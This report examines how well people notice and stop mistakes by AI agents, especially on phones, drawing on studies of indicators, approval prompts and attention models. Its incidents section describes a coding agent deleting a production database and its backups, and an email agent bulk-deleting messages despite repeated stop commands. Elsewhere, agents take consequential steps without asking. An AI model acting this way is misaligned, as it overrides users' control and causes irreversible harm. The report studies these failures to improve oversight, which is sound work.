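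Participants used three displays. One was an ordinary chat window, and another added a small text summary that stayed visible over the browser. The third, Sidekick, also showed a picture of the agent's screen and changed colour from green to red when the agent had trouble. When the user returned to the agent, Sidekick paused it and replayed its actions with a spoken explanation.

| Average per session | Chat | Chat and text summary | Sidekick |
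|---|---|---|---|
| Errors left in the spreadsheet | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Switches between tasks | 13.3 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| Time spent checking the agent per switch | 12.8 s | 10.5 s | 8.6 s |
| Total score (115 without an agent) | 148 | 139 | 162 |

Sidekick roughly halved the number of remaining errors without significantly increasing the time people spent checking the agent. The always-visible text summary made no significant difference to errors. One participant said that its unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine". An agent's chip that never changes could give the same false reassurance.

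The replay may have helped more than the colours with the planted errors. Sidekick's display turned yellow only after more than three failed actions in a row, so two wrong scores might not have triggered the change. The colours were better suited to showing that an agent was stuck. After more than eight failures in a row, the display turned red and Sidekick paused the agent, so a user who missed the colour still had time to respond.

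If the agent finished all three columns and made no other errors, people corrected about 58 percent of the planted errors with the chat window and 78 percent with Sidekick. They had unusually good reasons to check, because they saw their scores after each session and the penalty for each wrong entry equalled what 12 correct sums could earn. Chang and colleagues set the penalty this high because people in pilot studies had overlooked errors when it was lower.

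Participants switched tasks about once every 40 seconds, but even that may be too seldom to catch a phone agent's mistakes. If a wrong address is visible for ten seconds, someone who glances at the screen every 40 seconds has about a one in four chance of looking in time. Sidekick's replay worked because users could still correct a wrong score when they came back, but a replay after checkout would come too late to stop the order.

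### Designing for occasional checks

Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calm Agent* that designers should expect people to look at a running agent only occasionally. A task may run for hours while its user gives it a few seconds at a time, so the user should be able to leave, return and understand the task's state without reading through a conversation. They propose letting the user delegate a goal in words, adjust the running task with a button or other control, or check its state.

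Orvlet, a desktop prototype, shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen, with its status and main control. If nothing needs attention for three seconds, the label becomes semi-transparent until the user moves the pointer over it or starts using it again. If the agent needs information, its question appears at the edge of the screen without taking over the keyboard, and stays until the user reads or dismisses it.

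A faded label is less distracting but easier to miss. In the studies of camera lights and privacy dots, most people who weren't expecting small signs failed to notice them even at full strength. Fading could help if it makes the label more noticeable when it returns, since people who saw the webcam light usually looked soon after it came on. Jin and colleagues haven't tested either effect on users. They do recognise that when several tasks run at once, giving one request priority makes the others easy to overlook.

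Fading matters most when the user has forgotten about an agent, such as the one archiving email every morning, because the label is then the only sign that it is running. The label would also stay faded if the agent made a mistake without detecting it, because the agent would not request the user's attention.

Jin and colleagues illustrate the proposal with background music, clocks, share prices and the popularity of a software project. The user can easily correct a mistake in any of these at the next check. For a purchase or a message, occasional checks are safe only if the agent waits for the user before any step that can't be undone.

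## What the studies predict for phone agents

Nobody appears to have measured how many phone-agent users notice that an agent is running, or how many stop it before a mistake becomes irreversible. Any forecast must be based on numbers from other settings, where people saw different indicators, expected different things and had different amounts of practice.

| Case | Sign | Did people expect it? | Exposure | What researchers measured | Result |
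|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser warnings | Interrupting | No | Occasional repeats | Warnings heeded | 30–93% |
| Warnings in a brain scanner | Shown alone on a screen | Yes | Up to 20 showings in five days | Fixations per warning | Fell 19% |
| App permissions, three weeks | Interrupting | Yes | About 71 warnings | Dangerous apps refused | Fell from 87% to 55% |
| Android permission requests | Interrupting | Often | Six weeks of ordinary use | Requests accepted | 84% |
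| Webcam light | Passive | No | First or second | People who reported both light and recording | 24% at the screen, 3% beside it |
| Android dot, hidden use | Passive | No | First or second, after a demonstration | Hidden use reported correctly | 5% |
| Coding agent's prompts | Interrupting | Prompts yes, danger no | Many per session | Dangerous commands refused | 13.6% |
| Supervised browser agent | Recording of its screen | Agent yes, manipulation no | Eight tasks | Manipulation avoided where the agent needed a decision | 54% |
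| Silent defects in code | None | Agent yes, defect no | Six tasks | Defects fixed | 39% |
| Interruptions of a coding agent | None | Agent yes | Months of use | Turns interrupted | 5–9% |

The owner of a phone agent will see a small, passive indicator for months and will expect the agent to be active. No study in the table tests all three conditions together.

### The closest studies of agent users

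Kim, Joung and colleagues (2026) built AgentLens, a phone agent that works in the background and puts something on the screen only when it needs the user. Jin and colleagues cite it as an important example of just-in-time communication. AgentLens can show the app's full screen, part of it, or an interface generated for the occasion. In early trials, users preferred this to an agent that either took over the screen or worked entirely out of sight. Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled study with 21 people. But AgentLens decides when to appear, so people's reactions to its displays don't show whether they would catch a mistake the agent had missed.

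*Morae* (2025) is closer to the grocery problem. It describes a field study in which blind and low-vision people used an agent for tasks in apps. The agent often went ahead when the user's preference was unclear, and in 95 percent of cases the user did not know there was more than one valid option. Sighted users would probably do better because they can look at the screen, but someone writing to a friend isn't looking at it and may be just as unaware that the supermarket account offers two addresses.

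### An agent the user did not start

The webcam experiment by Portnoff and colleagues is a useful model for what happens when an agent starts by itself and a small sign comes on, because it covers people at the screen and people sitting beside it. While using the laptop, 24 of 98 people (24.5 percent) reported both the light and the recording. During the paper test, five people reported the light, and three of them (3.1 percent of the 98) also reported the recording.

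If *t* is the share of time that the user spends at the phone's screen, then:

chance of noticing and understanding = *t* × 24.5% + (1 − *t*) × 3.1%

For a user who is at the screen a third of the time, this comes to about 10 percent. If the user then has a 50 percent chance of stopping the agent before it does any harm, the sign and the stop button together protect about 5 percent of users. If the chance is 90 percent, they protect about 9 percent. No study gives the chance of stopping the agent in time, and the share of time at the screen is also an assumption, so these results only illustrate how the factors combine.

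| Sign and time at the screen | Notice and understand | Stop it, if 50% are in time | Stop it, if 90% are in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam light, a third of the time | 10% | 5% | 9% |
| Webcam light, a tenth of the time | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| Webcam light, all the time | 24% | 12% | 22% |
| Android dot, a third of the time | Under 2% | Under 1% | Under 2% |
| Pop-up naming the app, a third of the time | 24% | 12% | 21% |

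The last two rows are based on the results for hidden camera and microphone use in the simulated apps, which were 5 percent with the dot and 71 percent with the pop-up. Both rows are calculated on the assumption that nobody notices either sign while away from the screen.

The choice of sign affects the forecast most. Replacing the dot with the pop-up raises it about 14-fold, while increasing users' time at the screen from 10 to 100 percent raises it nearly fivefold. Increasing the share who respond in time from 50 to 90 percent less than doubles it. The 14-fold gain overstates the pop-up's advantage because the researchers had explained the pop-up beforehand. Even so, most users fail to stop the agent in every row of the table.

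An agent that runs every day gives its user more chances to notice it. If each run offered an independent 10 percent chance of noticing, about 96 percent of users would notice within 30 days. But the runs aren't independent, because a user who is asleep when the agent archives email at seven one morning will probably be asleep at seven the next.

Earlier surprises don't seem to make people more alert either. Of the 24 participants in Portnoff's study who said a webcam had once come on unexpectedly, only five noticed the sign during the computer task, compared with 81 of the 143 who had never had this happen. Portnoff and colleagues suspect that precautions, rather than the surprise itself, explain the gap, because people who had taken steps such as covering the lens may have stopped paying attention to the light.

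### Is there time to stop it?

The chance of stopping the agent in time depends on how long it takes to reach a step that can't be undone. People who looked at the webcam did so within four seconds when working on the laptop and within seven when doing the paper test. Opening a notification and pressing "Stop task" might take another five seconds, plus the time the user needs to decide. A grocery order that takes a minute or two leaves enough time for that.

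Other tasks don't leave enough time to stop the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a coding agent in the program Cursor that deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. It also describes another agent, OpenClaw, that began deleting emails in bulk from a Gmail inbox and continued despite repeated stop commands. For tasks like these, the chance of stopping the agent in time could be close to zero, which would then affect the forecast more than any other factor.

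The paper classes 60 of 695 incidents as failures that people could see but had no real opportunity to stop. Many of the others involved different failures, such as users not knowing what the agent was doing, so people could not necessarily have stopped the agent in the remaining 91 percent. The collection also covers only things that went wrong, which leaves out agents that users stopped without trouble.

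Some people will notice the indicator in time and still do nothing. *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants acted as military mission commanders. Adding a sound to the visual alerts made them notice more events, but they did not make significantly more decisions about them. The paper recommends offering possible responses along with the alert. For a phone agent, that would mean putting the stop button in the alert and saying what the agent is about to do.

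### A started agent that makes a mistake

For an agent that the user did start, the relevant number is how often people catch an error that nothing points out to them. Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers fixed 39 percent of silent defects. They could examine the code for as long as they liked, so the figure has to come down for someone who watches only part of the time. If the user watches a third of the run:

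⅓ × 39% = 13%

A user who has a 90 percent chance of stopping the agent in time prevents about 12 percent of errors. If the chance is 50 percent, the user prevents about 7 percent.

People may watch a phone agent for less than a third of the time it is working. In the experiment where people did sums while an agent filled in a spreadsheet, those with an ordinary chat window switched tasks about 13 times in eight minutes and checked the agent for about 13 seconds per switch. They spent at most 35 percent of the session checking it, even though they lost points for every error they missed.

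Scaling the catch rate by watching time is also crude. If the mother's address stays on the checkout page until the user comes back, one glance could be enough. If it appears for ten seconds at the end, a user who watched only the first third of the run would miss it. The programmers were also inspecting finished work, so they had time to think, which a live agent may not allow.

The kind of error also makes a large difference. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people work with a browser agent, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at one task, 5 of 10 at another and 10 of 12 at a third. Several participants looked further only if something in the result seemed unlikely. The mother's address would not seem unlikely, since the family has used it before.

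An agent waits at an approval prompt, so the 13.6 percent catch rate from Anthropic's test doesn't need to be scaled for time, but it does need to be scaled for how often the agent asks about the step that contains the error. Mittal and colleagues found 6,623 AI agent failures that users had described on Reddit. In 276 of them an agent took a consequential step without asking, and in 81 an agent asked when it should have gone ahead. People probably post more readily about a lost file than about a needless question, so the true ratio may be less lopsided, but the reports show that agents sometimes fail to ask when users want them to.

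| Control | Assumptions | Errors prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | A tenth of the run, 90% in time | 4% |
| Watching | A third of the run, 90% in time | 12% |
| Watching | The whole run, 90% in time | 35% |
| Prompt | Covers every error, 13.6% caught | 14% |
| Prompt | Covers half of the errors, 13.6% caught | 7% |
| Prompt | Covers every error, 60% caught | 60% |

The 60 percent comes from Yan's experiment, in which prompts described each errand in ordinary words. How well watching works depends most on what share of the run the user sees. Prompts must appear to prevent anything, but their effect depends most on what happens when the user reads them.

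The grocery household places 156 orders a year, so at one serious error per 100 orders it can expect about 16 errors in ten years. Prompts that catch 13.6 percent would leave 13 or 14 of them, and prompts that catch 60 percent would leave six. If watching the agent prevents 12 percent of errors and prompts independently catch 14 percent, using both would prevent about 24 percent. In practice the combined figure would be lower, because users who read prompts carefully are probably also the ones who check on the agent.

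### What draws the eye to an agent

The forecasts treat the time people spend looking as a given. The SEEV model, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens and his collaborators developed to describe how people scan displays such as cockpits, tries to explain it. The model scores how strongly each area of a display attracts the eyes. The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022), a guide to testing small drones, gives the formula as:

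P = sS − efEF + exEX + vV

The capital letters stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value, and the lower-case letters are the weights on each. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) explains the terms. Salience depends on physical properties of the event. Effort, which makes looking less likely, depends on how far the eyes have to move and on the person's other tasks. Expectancy is how often an area offers new information. Value is what the person gains by looking there or loses by not looking.

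In this example, each term has a made-up rating from 0 to 3, and every weight is 1. An area's score divided by the total for all areas gives its rough share of looking time.

| Area | S | EF | EX | V | Score | Share of looking | Share from EX and V alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message to a friend | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 70% | 45% |
| Agent's chip | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Agent's progress view | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 20% | 45% |

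The last column leaves out salience and effort, so it shows where people would look if information were all that mattered. *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, a study of simulated anaesthesia, calls this the EV version.

In this example, users reasonably pay little attention to the chip in either version because it never changes. The progress view, where the wrong address might appear, loses more than half of its share of attention because the user has to tap twice to reach it. Showing the address where the user already is would therefore help more than making the chip brighter.

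The model has predicted pilots' attention well. In tests by Wickens, Sebok, Bzostek and colleagues, its predictions of where pilots would look in a simulated 747 cockpit correlated at 0.85 with where they looked. An extended version predicted how quickly and accurately pilots noticed critical events, with correlations across conditions above 0.95. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) also compared the extended model with 25 studies of how often pilots missed unexpected events. High correlations show that the model is good at ranking displays, but not that it can predict what percentage of phone users will see a chip. Pilots also learn to scan their instruments in a way that phone users don't.

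The position of information on a display affects how well people monitor it, even when monitoring is their only task. In *Expectancy or Salience?*, participants watched a set of moving dials. An efficient observer looks more often at the dials that change fastest, and participants did this less well when those dials were at the edges of the display than when they were in the centre. A phone's status bar is also at the edge, though the eyes only have to move a few centimetres to reach it.

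### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools among jumbled, overlapping objects, much as an airport screener looks for weapons in luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in 100 did. People tend to stop looking sooner when they almost never find anything.

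Errors were much more common in most of the experiments behind the forecast than in the grocery example, where one order in 100 is wrong, so a household would probably catch a smaller share of errors than the participants in those experiments did.

The predicted drop in catch rates depends on how the effect from the search experiment is applied. In that experiment, the share of tools found fell from 93 to 70 percent, or by about a quarter. Reducing the 39 percent catch rate for silent defects by a quarter gives 29 percent. But the odds of finding a tool fell by a factor of 5.7 (from about 13:1 to about 2.3:1), and dividing the odds of catching a silent defect by 5.7 gives a catch rate of only 10 percent. The same two methods reduce Yan's 60 percent to 45 or 21 percent.

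With the harsher method, rarity alone would explain most of the gap between Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command among their ordinary prompts. The 13.6 percent therefore already includes some of the effect of rarity and shouldn't be reduced by the same amount again.

Checking an address is easier than searching a suitcase because the address is usually in the same place on the page. Users don't have to search for it, so they have less opportunity to give up early. They can still get into the habit of assuming it is right.

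### Would people do better on their own phones?

Results will probably be worse on a phone. Nearly everyone in the laboratory studies sat in front of the device throughout, but phones spend much of the day in pockets and bags, often on silent, where users can't see even a pulsing red sign. When the phone is in the user's hand, the agent's chip has to compete for attention with a couple of dozen notifications a day, and the screen has less room to show what the agent is doing.

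On the other hand, if an uninvited agent opened apps and typed in full view, nearly anyone holding the phone would notice, and the webcam figures would be far too pessimistic. But an agent that takes over the screen also prevents people from using their phones while it works, and designers are moving away from this. Phone operating systems have normally tied a running app to the physical display. *AOHP* (2026), an open-source system for phone agents, separates the two with virtual displays so that an agent can work without disturbing what the user is doing. Gemini also works in a virtual environment.

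People also have more reason to protect their own money and messages than a paid tester has to protect a stranger's files, and extra care seems to help. Sixteen of Dissanayake's programmers fixed one silent defect and missed the other. Before learning the results, they rated themselves nearly a point more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they fixed the defect.

Owners may not take that care every week. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked more when a task was important and less when they were in a hurry or the AI had been doing well. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Another watched YouTube while a coding agent worked. So owners' concern for their money should help most with a large bank transfer and least with a routine grocery order the agent has placed many times.

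The forecast for an unexpected agent is probably too high for agents that work in the background and show only a small chip. For an agent's mistakes, 13.6 percent looks low for a phone owner who reads a plainly worded question about their own address, while Yan's 60 percent looks high once errors become rare. The true figure could be almost anywhere between the two.

### Do agents make people worse at overseeing them?

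All of these numbers describe people at one point in time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people get worse at overseeing agents the more they use them. Users have to pursue their own goals while supervising an agent that produces more information than anyone can review. Repeated prompts lead to approval fatigue. Because the agent does the work, users also get out of practice and lose track of the situation, which makes them less able to step in when something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies may train later agents on these inattentive users' responses, which would make the problem worse.

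The argument builds on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is for situations the machine can't handle.

People who use phone agents seem more likely to lose track of the situation than to lose skills. Much of the evidence for lost skills comes from demanding work such as programming and essay writing, and people don't forget how to recognise their own address. But someone who has not opened the supermarket app for six months may not know that it stores their mother's address, or that it selects whichever address the last order used. They would have known both if they had been placing the orders themselves.

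The direct evidence that people oversee agents less well as they gain experience is mixed. GitHub reviewers approved more of the agents' code over time, but Dissanayake's frequent users of agents were no worse than others at finding silent defects, and experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners do. None of these studies shows whether a given person gets worse at catching an agent's errors over months of use.

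Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add friction at important moments and help people catch up on what the agent has been doing. They also recommend that employers rotate the people who supervise agents and train them to recognise fatigue. Households can't rotate supervisors, so they depend on developers to build in safeguards. At checkout, for example, the agent could show both saved addresses, which the user would have seen if they had placed the order themselves.
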